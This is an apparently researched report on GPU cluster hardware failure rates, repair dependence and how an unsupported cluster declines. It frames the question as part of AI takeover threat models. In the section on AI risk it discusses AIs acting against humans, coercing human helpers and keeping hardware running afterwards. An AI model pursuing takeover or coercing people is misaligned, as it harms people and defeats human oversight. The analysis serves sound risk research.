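# Hardware failures and skilled maintenance as limits on unsupported AI computing clusters

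## The question and how a GPU cluster is kept running

A GPU cluster is a group of computers, joined by a fast network, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Clusters for the largest models hold many thousands of GPUs, and at that size something breaks every few hours or days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model. Clusters stay productive because technicians replace what breaks with stored spare parts, and manufacturers take back what nobody on site can fix. Could a large cluster stay productive without that support? If so, for how long, at what size and for what kind of work?

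Support here covers four things, and a site can lose any one of them and keep the rest. Manufacturer's service means that engineers at the company that made the hardware accept failed parts, issue software fixes and help with faults the owner cannot explain. A supply of spare parts counts separately because parts can also come from a storeroom or a dealer. Liquid-cooling expertise is the skill of keeping coolant clean and flowing and preventing leaks. On-site technicians are the people who open the machines.

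A cluster can lose one kind of support and keep the others. A company under sanctions might run out of parts while still employing excellent technicians. A remote site with a full storeroom might have nobody who can tell which part is bad. An owner of air-cooled machines loses nothing when the liquid-cooling engineers leave. Ordinary contracts also divide the work. Under NVIDIA's reference design for clusters of DGX B300 servers (NVIDIA, 2025), NVIDIA staff lead the installation and first start-up, and the customer then handles daily operation with NVIDIA's support in the background. A customer who lost that support would still have its own staff, however good or bad they were. In this report, "unsupported cluster" means a cluster that lacks manufacturer's service, a supply of parts or trained technicians, and which of these is missing will be stated each time.

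### From the chip outward

Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, describes a mid-sized cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs that five companies operated together to train a model with 102 billion parameters. Each GPU has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that share a package with the processor and hold the model's numbers during training. HBM has a small number of spare rows of memory cells, and the hardware substitutes one when a row goes bad. Eight substitutions for uncorrectable errors within one bank of memory trigger a flag to replace the GPU. The technician replaces the memory and processor together because they share a package.

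Each server (or node) holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, two tebibytes of ordinary memory, and network cards. Inside the server, links called NVLink carry 1.8 terabytes per second to and from each GPU. *HardwareDx*, a Google paper on machine repair (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), counts more than 100 field-replaceable units in a machine, meaning parts that a technician can swap on site. According to the paper, the whole machine stops working when one component fails, so a bad cable can take eight good GPUs out of use.

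Each of Lablup's servers has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second for traffic between GPUs. A second network connects the servers to storage, and a third carries management traffic. Fibre links need an optical transceiver at each end, a plug-in part that turns electrical signals into light and back. Switches pass the traffic between servers. The storage system holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state that let it restart. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how that company trained an open-weight model on up to about 10,500 GPUs. One checkpoint from the main training run took up 7.7 terabytes.

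A cluster also needs power and cooling. Four DGX B300 servers in one rack draw about 56 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Newer designs pack the GPUs more tightly. In a second reference design, NVIDIA (2025) puts 72 GPUs in a rack, in 18 compute trays of four, with nine trays of NVLink switches and eight shelves of power supplies. Liquid cools the GPUs and processors, air cools the rest, and a block of eight racks needs 1.2 megawatts. NVIDIA also lists nine NVLink switches for the still newer GB300 rack, along with 72 network ports of 800 gigabits per second. Such a rack has more shared parts than nine separate eight-GPU servers, and a fault in a shared part affects more GPUs. Reflection AI, which used GB300 racks, traced most of its NVLink faults to the switches.

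NVIDIA advises that the building for its liquid-cooled racks should have no single point of failure and should allow "concurrent maintainability", meaning staff can service any part of the power and cooling without shutting the computers down. This design still depends on people to do the maintenance.

### Training and inference

In synchronous training, each GPU works on its own share of the data or the model, and all the GPUs must combine their results before any can begin the next step. If one result is missing, the others wait. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, notes that one failed GPU can halt the entire job. A slow server holds the whole job to its own pace. Restarting also requires the full number of servers. Lablup's scheduler would not launch a 60-server job on 59 servers, because a partial start deadlocks the communication software, so every automatic retry failed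 while fewer than 60 servers were healthy.

Stops waste a lot of training time even when recovery is quick. Reflection AI's main training run used 6,144 GPUs and went through 103 recoveries in about 20 days of running, or one every 4.7 hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step. Training speed then rose slowly back to normal, and a typical restart lost about an hour in total. On 19 occasions, the run crashed again before it had returned to full speed.

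Inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, tolerates breakage much better. Each server, or small group of servers, holds its own copy of the model and answers its own requests, so losing one copy reduces capacity but doesn't stop the others. Reflection AI's reinforcement-learning run combined inference and training in one job. About 80% of the job's resources generated the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference, and the rest trained the model on the results. When an inference machine failed, the software moved its work to healthy machines and training continued, but training-side failures, about 16% of all failures, forced the whole job to restart.

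The contrast weakens when a model is too big for one server, because the servers that share it then depend on each other. Some of Reflection AI's inference repairs interrupted healthy machines for this reason. But a capable model can fit on one server. Reflection AI's model has 501 billion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, and the eight GPUs in one of Lablup's servers have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total.

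### One fault, from detection to repair

When a GPU drops off its server's internal connection during a training run, its driver writes a numbered error to the system log, and monitoring software picks it up. At the Chinese company ByteDance, such software also tracks GPU temperatures, memory repairs and the speed of internal links without slowing the job, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Some faults leave no such record. Reflection AI found that a failed network card could leave the job hanging, because a bug in the communication software hid the error until a timer ran out. Lablup's operators noticed slow servers only by comparing speeds between sessions.

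Software then removes the server from the job, puts a spare in its place and restarts the job from its last checkpoint. This requires no manual work, but a healthy spare must be available. Lablup kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. Reflection AI gave 16 of the 18 trays in each rack to the main job and used the other two for less important work until the main job needed them. ByteDance's engineers often preferred to remove a suspect machine at once rather than search for the exact cause, because idle GPUs cost more than removing a healthy machine by mistake. This policy makes sense at a site that can repair servers. At a site that can't, tests can still identify healthy servers and return them to use, but each broken server permanently shrinks the reserve.

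The withdrawn server now needs a diagnosis, and software does much of this work too. Many faults need no repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, cites two figures for the share of failures that cleared when operators restarted training on the same hardware: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. These figures differ too much for either to be used as a general rate. If a restart fails, operators can reset the GPU, then reboot the server, then power-cycle it. *Guard* (2026) describes this kind of escalation, with a health check after each step, until the server passes or the operator replaces it.

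If the fault remains after those steps, Google's procedure runs many hours of stress tests, and a diagnostic program uses the results to identify which of the hundred-odd parts is most likely at fault. A technician must then work on the machine by hand. The technician may only need to reseat the part, which means pulling it out and plugging it back in, and Wen and colleagues report that this fixes many failures. Otherwise the technician replaces the part, which requires a spare. The machine is then tested again, and if it fails, the process repeats. After a set number of rounds, the case goes to expert technicians.

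Some hardware has to leave the site, and the last step in Reflection AI's repair process is to hand it to the vendor. One GPU in Lablup's cluster had 254 rows of memory remapped over 55 days, all for faults that the hardware corrects by itself, and never logged an error code. Then the server stopped recognising it and the operators had it replaced. Operators can also need outside help when nothing has broken. Training on Lablup's cluster at first took more than eight hours to start, and the cause became clear only when the model developer, the cloud operator, NVIDIA, the storage company and Lablup compared their measurements. After the fix, training started in less than eight minutes.

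A repaired server must pass one more set of tests, again run by software, before it goes back to work. These tests take 2 to 2.5 hours at Reflection AI.

Software resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures in Reflection AI's reinforcement-learning run without human help. "Resolved" here means that useful work resumed, usually on other machines, whether or not anyone had fixed the broken one. The company relied on its cloud providers for repairs. Software therefore keeps the job going by drawing on a stock of healthy servers that technicians and vendors refill.

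### Why it matters for AI risk

Some scenarios of AI catastrophe suppose that an AI system could act against people and keep running afterwards. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines the most demanding version of that condition. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, such that if every human suddenly died "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Even to avoid powering down, these systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their own hardware. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She thinks AIs will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years.

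Cotra and Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, partly because robots themselves break down and need repair, and because much industrial know-how exists only in workers' heads. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a lower threshold, "adequacy", which machines reach in a sector when they can produce anything at all there without humans. She writes that machines haven't yet reached it in any major sector, though they may be close in AI research.

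The research group AI Impacts used the same dependence to argue against sudden extinction. Data centres need a power grid that people run and parts that people make. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires a supply chain that has only a few key companies at each stage and relies on a great deal of unwritten skill. An AI that killed the people who do this work would therefore destroy itself.

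AI Impacts considers four objections. The first is that the AI might work out how to do everything alone, but it could not be confident of that without trying, and even a robot with perfect hands would have to learn each trade. The second is that it might practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. The third is that it might coerce or persuade the people who have the skills. AI Impacts grants that this is possible, but there are many of these people and they are scattered around the world. The fourth is that it might not care whether it survives. In that case it presumably has no long-term goals, which removes much of the reason for expecting it to kill everyone.

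One reader of a crosspost, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely have secured its independence beforehand. That seems right for a vastly superhuman system, but it leaves the question open for weaker ones. Another reader worried about a weaker AI that could do terrible damage but was too foolish to see that it would soon need a repairman. A third suggested that the AI might have enough automated industry to give it years to learn repair. Whether it would have years depends on the hardware, and the only figure AI Impacts offers is the working life of a GPU. A cluster might stop being useful well before its GPUs wear out, or it might run for longer on the GPUs that still work.

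This report examines a less extreme case than Cotra's. Everybody is alive, the chip factories are running, and spare parts such as transceivers exist, but the site has poor access to them or to anyone who could install them, perhaps because of an embargo, a war or a need for secrecy. The AI could have human helpers, skilled or not. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers could matter a great deal in a takeover. Keeping one existing cluster running takes far fewer people than supplying the world with chips. The cluster also doesn't have to last indefinitely. Reflection AI's main training run took 22 days and its reinforcement learning about four weeks, and a finished model is useful for as long as some servers can run it.

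## Failure records from working clusters

How long a cluster could last without repairs depends on how often its parts fail and how many of those failures a restart can fix. Operators of several large clusters have published failure counts, though each counted something slightly different.

### Meta's two large training runs

The best-known count of failures comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for such things as firmware upgrades and changes to the training data. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

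GPU faults caused most of the interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and HBM caused 72. The GPU's small on-chip memory caused 19, and its system processor, a controller that takes over tasks from the driver, caused 17. Heat contacts and sensors caused six, and silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns wrong results without raising an error, caused another six. Outside the GPU, Meta counted 54 software bugs, 35 faults in network switches and cables, and 32 cases of unplanned server maintenance. All other server parts, including network cards, disks, power supplies and ordinary memory, caused only 21. Nine interruptions had other or unknown causes.

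The published table gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage must be wrong, and the paper's total for all GPU problems (58.7%) includes the same error. The correct total is 268 of 419, or 64%.

Meta also wrote that the run, which used 2,048 servers for almost two months, needed "significant manual intervention" only three times. As with Reflection AI's automatic recoveries, this means only that software kept the job going. Meta didn't report how many repairs were made or parts replaced, and technicians may have replaced hardware many times.

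*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer recurring job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, calculated from 110,592 server-days (2,048 servers for 54 days). Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions. The newer job spent 95–97% of its time making progress, compared with a little over 90% for Llama 3. The paper lists 678 interruptions, which would take about ten weeks to accumulate at the stated rate.

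HBM caused the most interruptions in the newer list, 155 (22.9%), and Meta describes it as a problem that has risen to the top. But the rate of HBM failures fell slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.53 per 1,000 server-days. HBM leads because the rate of interruptions that Meta attributes to faulty GPUs fell much further, from 1.3 to 0.17. Meta credits this larger drop to fixes for particular kinds of failure and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", a policy that needs a steady supply of spares.

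Several other entries depended on support that an isolated site might lack. A firmware bug that switched solid-state disks to read-only mode accounts for a growing number of the disk failures. Such a bug can affect every disk of the same model, and normally only the manufacturer can issue a fix. Faults in the operating system's kernel, by contrast, usually cleared when software rebooted the server. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but this reflects how well Meta cools its buildings and can't be used to predict the effects of poor cooling.

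The failure rate per server can also vary with cluster size. Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is 6.4 failures per 1,000 server-days, nearly three times the rate at 32,000 GPUs.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption is very hard to find. In 37 of the 678 interruptions in the newer record, either the training produced values that were not valid numbers or an evaluation of the model showed that something had gone wrong. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to identify the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

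They also built a test for such servers. It repeats training on the same data on a single server, under settings that make the arithmetic come out the same each time. If the saved results differ, the hardware has produced an error. The test needs no spare parts, but someone must know to run it or software must be set up to run it.

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes the same problem on IBM's clusters. A job with corrupted HBM kept running with no apparent fault until the training loss, a measure of the model's error, came out too high. The two quicker levels of NVIDIA's diagnostic program could not detect the fault. The third level could, but it cannot share the GPUs with other jobs, so IBM runs it when they are idle.

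These cases should be rare in a small cluster. Meta found seven bad servers in roughly 295,000 server-days, and at that rate a cluster of 63 servers would get one about every two years. This counts only the servers that Meta caught. A site without anyone able to investigate might also have more interruptions from each bad server, since each one caused about five on average even with Meta's engineers looking for it.

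### How much the rate moves

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two of Meta's research clusters. One had about 16,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, and the other had about 8,000. Many researchers shared the clusters, running jobs on anywhere from one GPU to more than 4,000. Kokolis and colleagues calculated the failure rate using only jobs on more than 128 GPUs. They counted a failure when the scheduling software reported a dead server, or when a job crashed and its hardware failed a serious health check during the job's last ten minutes or the five minutes after it ended. This should exclude most ordinary programming errors by users.

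The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. This nearly threefold gap is surprising because the two clusters shared a design and an owner. Differences in logging alone do not seem to explain it, since the larger cluster's GPUs were also swapped out about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the heavier work on the larger cluster may have taxed its GPUs more. They give only the ratio of the swap rates, though the number of GPUs swapped would have been more useful here.

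The failure rate also varied over time within a single cluster. On the larger one, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5. In late 2023 a driver bug caused most failures until a patch fixed it. In spring 2024 Meta added a health check for storage connections, and storage became a leading cause of failures. In early summer a few servers with bad network links raised the rate on both clusters. New checks tend to make a cluster look less reliable because they reveal faults that were probably already there. An operator who could no longer get driver patches would have had to tolerate the late 2023 bug or find a workaround.

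A few servers caused many of the job failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemons", servers that repeatedly made jobs fail but that the normal health checks and repairs had not picked out. They made up 1.2% of the larger cluster and 1.7% of the smaller one. The team found them by examining each server's history, including its error codes, its repair tickets and the failed jobs it had hosted. GPUs were at fault in 28% of the lemons, ordinary memory modules in 21% and PCIe, the internal connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, in 15%. The remaining causes included network cards, power supplies and optics. After Meta dealt with the lemons, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

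This is one of the more encouraging findings for an unsupported cluster. An isolated owner can find the lemons with records and patience, and leaving them switched off removes less than 2% of the machines. But the owner cannot replace them, as Meta did.

### Clusters of a few hundred GPUs

A site that had to manage without support would probably be far smaller than Meta's. The closest match in size is the cluster of 504 B200 GPUs described earlier. Over 55 days, Lablup recorded 17 failure events on the cluster's 63 servers, or about one every three days and 4.9 per 1,000 server-days. Five involved NVLink, two were memory errors, and two were GPUs that lost their internal connection to the server. One GPU's system processor stopped responding, and two servers became unreachable. The other five varied and included servers that had only slowed down.

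Ten of the 17 events came with a numbered error from the GPU driver. For these, NVIDIA recommends first restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server, depending on the error, rather than replacing a part. The count of 17 is probably too low, because the driver's error codes do not cover network cards, optical cables or slowed PCIe links, and Lablup's analysis did not include separate monitoring of these.

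As at Meta, the problems were concentrated in a few servers. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. Some of those exclusions were precautions, so the servers were not necessarily broken each time. Lablup's software made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 chains of retries, and only four chains ended with the training running again. Manual recovery was less successful, working 12.5% of the time.

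Other small clusters had similar failure rates. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an open model with 65 billion parameters, reports hardware problems almost every week on a 480-GPU cluster. With 60 servers in use, one problem a week would be 2.4 per 1,000 server-days. The team kept four spare servers. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one to two GPU failures a week for the BLOOM model on 384 GPUs, or between 3 and 6 per 1,000 server-days.

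Meta's training of an earlier model, OPT-175B, went much worse. The same survey reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100s, from hardware, infrastructure and other outside causes, or about 23 per 1,000 server-days. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures during inference, cites a finding that dealing with failures took up 56% of OPT's training time. Meta's later runs were interrupted only a sixth to a tenth as often per server. Better hardware may explain some of the improvement, but practice presumably does too, and a team running its first cluster in isolation would have no such experience.

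### Crashed servers and logged errors

IBM's figures look much lower. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* reports that an average of about 2% of servers crashed each month over two years, with a worst case of 5%. These percentages correspond to about 0.7 and 1.6 crashes per 1,000 server-days. *ReviveMoE* credits IBM with hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month, with many failures needing vendor repair, but IBM's percentages are for server crashes, and they are an average and a worst case rather than the ends of a normal range.

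The most common cause of these crashes was a failure of the baseboard that holds a server's GPUs. Failures of NVLink or its switches came next. In both cases IBM had to take the machine out of the cluster, and the vendor did most of the repairs. Ordinary memory modules also caused crashes, but IBM's own staff could replace them and get the server back fairly quickly. To keep jobs at full size, IBM held about 10% of its servers in reserve and topped up the reserve with repaired or new machines.

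IBM's percentage counts only crashes, so it leaves out many faults. The most frequent fault was a PCIe link that dropped to a lower speed, and resetting the link fixed at least 95% of cases. Other faults slowed a job badly without stopping it. During one run on 768 GPUs, each training step suddenly took almost three times as long. The engineers checked all 96 servers and found one with a faulty power card. That server had cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150 to protect them, and the other 95 servers had to wait for it at every step.

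Studies at the other extreme count every serious error in the logs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) did this for Delta, a University of Illinois system used by academic researchers across the United States. Delta's 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors over 895 days, and its 608 H100s logged 1,821 over 146 days. Converted to eight-GPU servers, these are rates of about 296 and 164 errors per 1,000 server-days, dozens of times the rates above. Most were memory-access errors, which a bug in a user's program can also cause, and a single fault could leave several log entries.

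Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100. Most of the difference comes from capacity, because these H100s had 96 gigabytes of memory each and the A100s had 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24% shorter on the H100s. Both models had 512 spare memory rows per GPU, despite the difference in capacity. On the H100s, 8 of 24 attempts to substitute a spare row failed, compared with none of 34 on the A100s.

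The rest of the H100 did better. The H100s had three errors in the GPU's system processor and none on NVLink, compared with 3,857 and 1,922 for the A100s. Cui and colleagues credit improved drivers and the packaging of these particular H100s, each of which shares a module with a CPU. H100s in conventional eight-GPU servers are unlikely to show quite the same improvement. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which also used H100s, had many problems with faulty GPUs.

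The table puts the main records on one scale. The Delta figures are per eight GPUs, because its servers hold four or eight.

| Source | Hardware | What the count covers | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions of one job, software included | 3.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions of one job, software included | 2.3 |
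| Kokolis and colleagues | About 16,000 A100s | Server-related failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 6.5 |
| Kokolis and colleagues | About 8,000 A100s | Server-related failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | Recorded failure events, some slow servers included | 4.9 |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Thousands of GPUs | Servers that crashed | 0.7 (worst case 1.6) |
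| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | Uncorrectable memory errors | 0.7 |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | Uncorrectable memory errors | 2.2 |

In most of the evidence, large training jobs were interrupted about 2 to 7 times per 1,000 server-days. The rate was well above that in bad months and for inexperienced teams.

### How many failures are permanent

At a site without repairs, interruptions matter less than servers that stay broken until someone works on them by hand. None of these operators published how many servers failed this way, so the number has to be pieced together from partial data.

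Delta has the clearest record of GPU replacements. Its staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they would no longer start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors and failed row substitutions. These are yearly rates of about 0.4% for A100s and 0.8% for H100s. With so few replacements, the rates are uncertain, and the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half of the time. Lablup's cluster was used more heavily and had one known GPU replacement in 55 days. That would be 1.3% a year, but a rate based on one event is unreliable.

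Other parts break too, and GPUs accounted for only 28% of the causes among Meta's lemons. If that share held for all permanent failures, Delta's replacements would imply between 0.3 and 0.6 broken servers per 1,000 server-days from all parts. IBM's average of 0.7 crashes is close to this, and the main causes of those crashes were boards and links that needed repair or replacement. The agreement is partly luck, since the assumption about lemons is rough and some crashed servers may have recovered after a reboot.

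A reasonable estimate is therefore 0.3 to 0.7 permanent failures per 1,000 server-days. With 2.3 to 6.5 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, roughly 5% to 30% of interruptions would be permanent failures, and about 10% seems a fair guess. A cluster of 63 servers would lose between 7 and 16 of them in a year without repairs.

The estimate could easily be too low. A server with a part that only needs reseating is still out of use until somebody reseats it, and Delta's replacement records and IBM's crash records would each miss some of these cases. A site with staff but no spare parts could recover those servers. If it had parts but no manufacturer's service, it could also replace memory modules, as IBM's staff did, but a failed GPU baseboard would probably leave eight GPUs idle.

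### Do GPUs wear out?

All of this assumes a constant failure rate, which would be wrong if GPUs wore out after a few years. After almost two and a half years, more than 99% of Delta's A100s had needed no replacement. That fits badly with a claim, which circulates without published data behind it, that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. If GPUs failed at random with an average life of three years, more than half would have failed in that time. Heavier use might shorten their lives, but even if every one of the 268 GPU-related interruptions in Llama 3's training had destroyed a GPU, the loss would be about 11% a year, and roughly 70% of the GPUs would still be working after three years.

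The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. The laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Titan needed three large rounds of rework to last that long, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards, so its record supports AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years less than it first appears to. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) covers more than 30,000 Titan GPUs, so over 11,000 must have been installed after the original set. An owner who could not replace circuit boards would have had far fewer working GPUs over the same period.

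The rework suggests faults in particular batches of hardware, which makes Titan hard to use as a measure of ordinary ageing. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), another study of the same data, analyses the old and new batches separately for this or a similar reason. The laboratory's own analysis found that reliability depended on how well the GPUs shed heat. Failures varied with details of the cooling design and how the scheduler placed jobs, so a GPU's position in the room could matter as well as its age.

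At least one resource in modern GPUs, the supply of spare memory rows, visibly runs down. The eight failed substitutions on Delta's H100s occurred within the first months of operation, so this can happen even in new GPUs. These records don't include lifetimes for fans, power supplies or network parts.

The evidence suggests that most GPUs in a well-kept cluster would outlast three years, though an owner with a bad batch could lose far more than the average. Many individual GPUs could perhaps last five to seven years, but that is little evidence of how long the rest of the cluster would last.

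### What professional care leaves out of the record

Every cluster in these records had people who tested the machines before use, kept them cool, and fixed or replaced the bad ones. The published failure rates therefore describe clusters whose worst servers were continually being removed. Kokolis and colleagues think that without this removal large jobs would hardly run, because a failed job would keep being assigned to the same bad server. Operators who could not replace the servers they removed would eventually have to choose between running a smaller job and readmitting a server they distrust, a choice Meta rarely had to make.

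The records also do not show what happens when operating conditions deteriorate. Even in Meta's building, midday heat changed the speed of Llama 3 training by 1–2% over the day because warmer GPUs lowered their clock speeds. None of these studies covered servers running with dirty coolant or through repeated power cuts. Titan's data suggest that heat would raise the failure rate, but they come from a cooled machine hall and cannot be extrapolated to a hot warehouse.

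Most of the observation periods are also short. The Llama 3 record covers 54 days, Lablup's failure count covers 55 and Delta's H100 data covers 146. New hardware often has early faults, which would make these rates too high for later years, while later wear would make them too low. The published data on current GPUs are not enough to show which effect is larger.

Some differences might favour the unsupported site. It could run its GPUs less hard than a company racing to finish a model, and Meta's lightly loaded cluster suggests that this could help. It might also do only inference, in which case many of the interruptions counted here would have stopped only one server's output for a while.

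These figures may not apply to newer hardware, because almost all of them come from servers with four or eight GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues expected that rack-sized systems would make the whole rack the unit of repair. Reflection AI's main run used such racks and had about 6.7 recoveries per 1,000 server-days, counting every eight GPUs as one server. That rate is at the top of the range for the older designs, even though cloud providers repaired the racks.

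## Calculating how a cluster declines without repairs

The failure records show about 2 to 7 interruptions of large training jobs per 1,000 server-days, and perhaps 0.3 to 0.7 permanent failures over the same number of server-days. The interruption rate determines how much time a job loses each week, and the permanent failure rate determines how many servers are left after a year. A cluster can have a low rate of one and a high rate of the other. The calculations below use an example cluster of 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers.

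### How often work stops

If servers fail independently and at a constant rate, the mean time to failure of a job is

MTTF = 1 / (*N* × *r*)

where *N* is the number of servers the job uses and *r* is the number of failures per server per day. Doubling the number of servers halves the time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues compared this formula with real jobs on Meta's larger research cluster and found a close match for jobs on 4 to 512 servers. For 128 servers, a rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days gives 3.4 days, or 82 hours. A rate of 6.5 gives 29 hours.

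Kokolis and colleagues report that jobs on 1,024 GPUs fail every 7.9 hours, which does not match their rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. Jobs would fail that often only if the rate were about 24. They also report around 10 hours for jobs four times as large, which should fail sooner. Their projection of 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs does match the rate, so the right figure for 1,024 GPUs is probably the 29 hours that the rate implies.

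A job that stops goes back to its last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints often takes time away from training, while saving them rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by a research group that studies trends in AI, derives the best compromise. Let *w* be the time that training pauses for each save and *t* the time between saves. Saving then uses up a share *w*/*t* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and wastes *t*/2, so repeated work uses up a share *N* × *r* × *t*/2. The total is smallest when

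*t* = √(2*w* / (*N* × *r*))

Kokolis and colleagues use the same formula, which dates from 1974. If a save takes five minutes, as they assume, the example cluster should save every 2.2 hours at the higher failure rate and every 3.7 hours at the lower one.

Their simplified formula for effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which training makes progress, is

*E* ≈ [1 − *N* × *r* × (*u* + *t*/2)] / (1 + *w*/*t*)

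where *u* is the time needed to restart the job. The top line subtracts the time spent on restarts and repeated work, and the bottom line accounts for saving. The formula holds only when *u* + *t*/2 is much shorter than the mean time to failure, which is true here.

If a restart takes 20 minutes, the 128-server job makes progress 92% of the time at the higher failure rate and 95% at the lower one. At 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, the worst monthly average on Meta's larger cluster, it still makes progress 85% of the time. Cutting the training pause for each save from five minutes to ten seconds raises the 92% to 97%. Interruptions are therefore manageable for a cluster of this size.

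The simplified formula leaves out the time a job spends waiting for a healthy server. The full version includes this wait, which can reduce effective training time more than any other factor. Suppose the cluster has no spare servers, one interruption in ten needs a repair, and each repair takes two days. The average wait per interruption is then 0.2 days, and effective training time at the higher failure rate falls from 92% to just under 80%. Without the repair, a job that needs all 128 servers cannot restart.

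### Losing servers for good

None of the operators published a rate of permanent failures, so each scenario below assumes one. The cluster starts with 128 servers and permanently loses the same fraction *p* of its remaining servers every month, which leaves 128 × (1 − *p*)^*m* servers after *m* months.

The estimated rate of permanent failures is 0.9% to 2.1% a month. A monthly loss of 2% is therefore near the top of the range estimated from the records of well-kept clusters, and 0.5% is optimistic. IBM's worst monthly figure for crashed servers was 5%. The 5% scenario would require a rate that high every month, which might happen with poor cooling or a bad batch of hardware.

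| Permanent losses per month | Servers left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Share of full output over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 121 | 113 | 107 | 91% |
| 2% | 100 | 79 | 62 | 71% |
| 5% | 69 | 37 | 20 | 46% |

These are averages, and a small cluster can lose noticeably more or fewer servers by chance. At 2% a month, about 19 out of 20 such clusters would have between 91 and 109 working servers after the first year.

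The last column compares the cluster's total output with that of one that kept all 128 servers running. It uses a formula from *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. If servers fail at a constant yearly rate λ, each server delivers on average (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / λ years of work over a mission of *T* years. In Turyshev's example, a loss rate of 10% a year makes each unit of computing 27% more expensive over five years, and a rate of 20% makes it 58% more expensive. The formula counts the output of every working server, so it suits inference. Even at a loss rate of 5% a month, the cluster would produce almost half as many answers over three years as a fully maintained one, most of them early on.

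A shrinking cluster can seem to improve because its jobs are interrupted less often. If the cluster loses 2% of its servers a month, 62 will be left after three years. A job on those 62 would stop every 60 hours instead of every 29, assuming the interruption rate per server stays the same.

A training job that needs a fixed number of servers is less forgiving. The time it can last follows from a formula in Couto, Secci and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and Survivability Analysis of Data Center Network Topologies*. They were interested in data centres inside sealed shipping containers, where repair is difficult, and they assumed no repair at all. If each of *F* parts has an average life *L*, the expected time until *f* of them have failed is

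*L* × [1/*F* + 1/(*F* − 1) + … + 1/(*F* − *f* + 1)]

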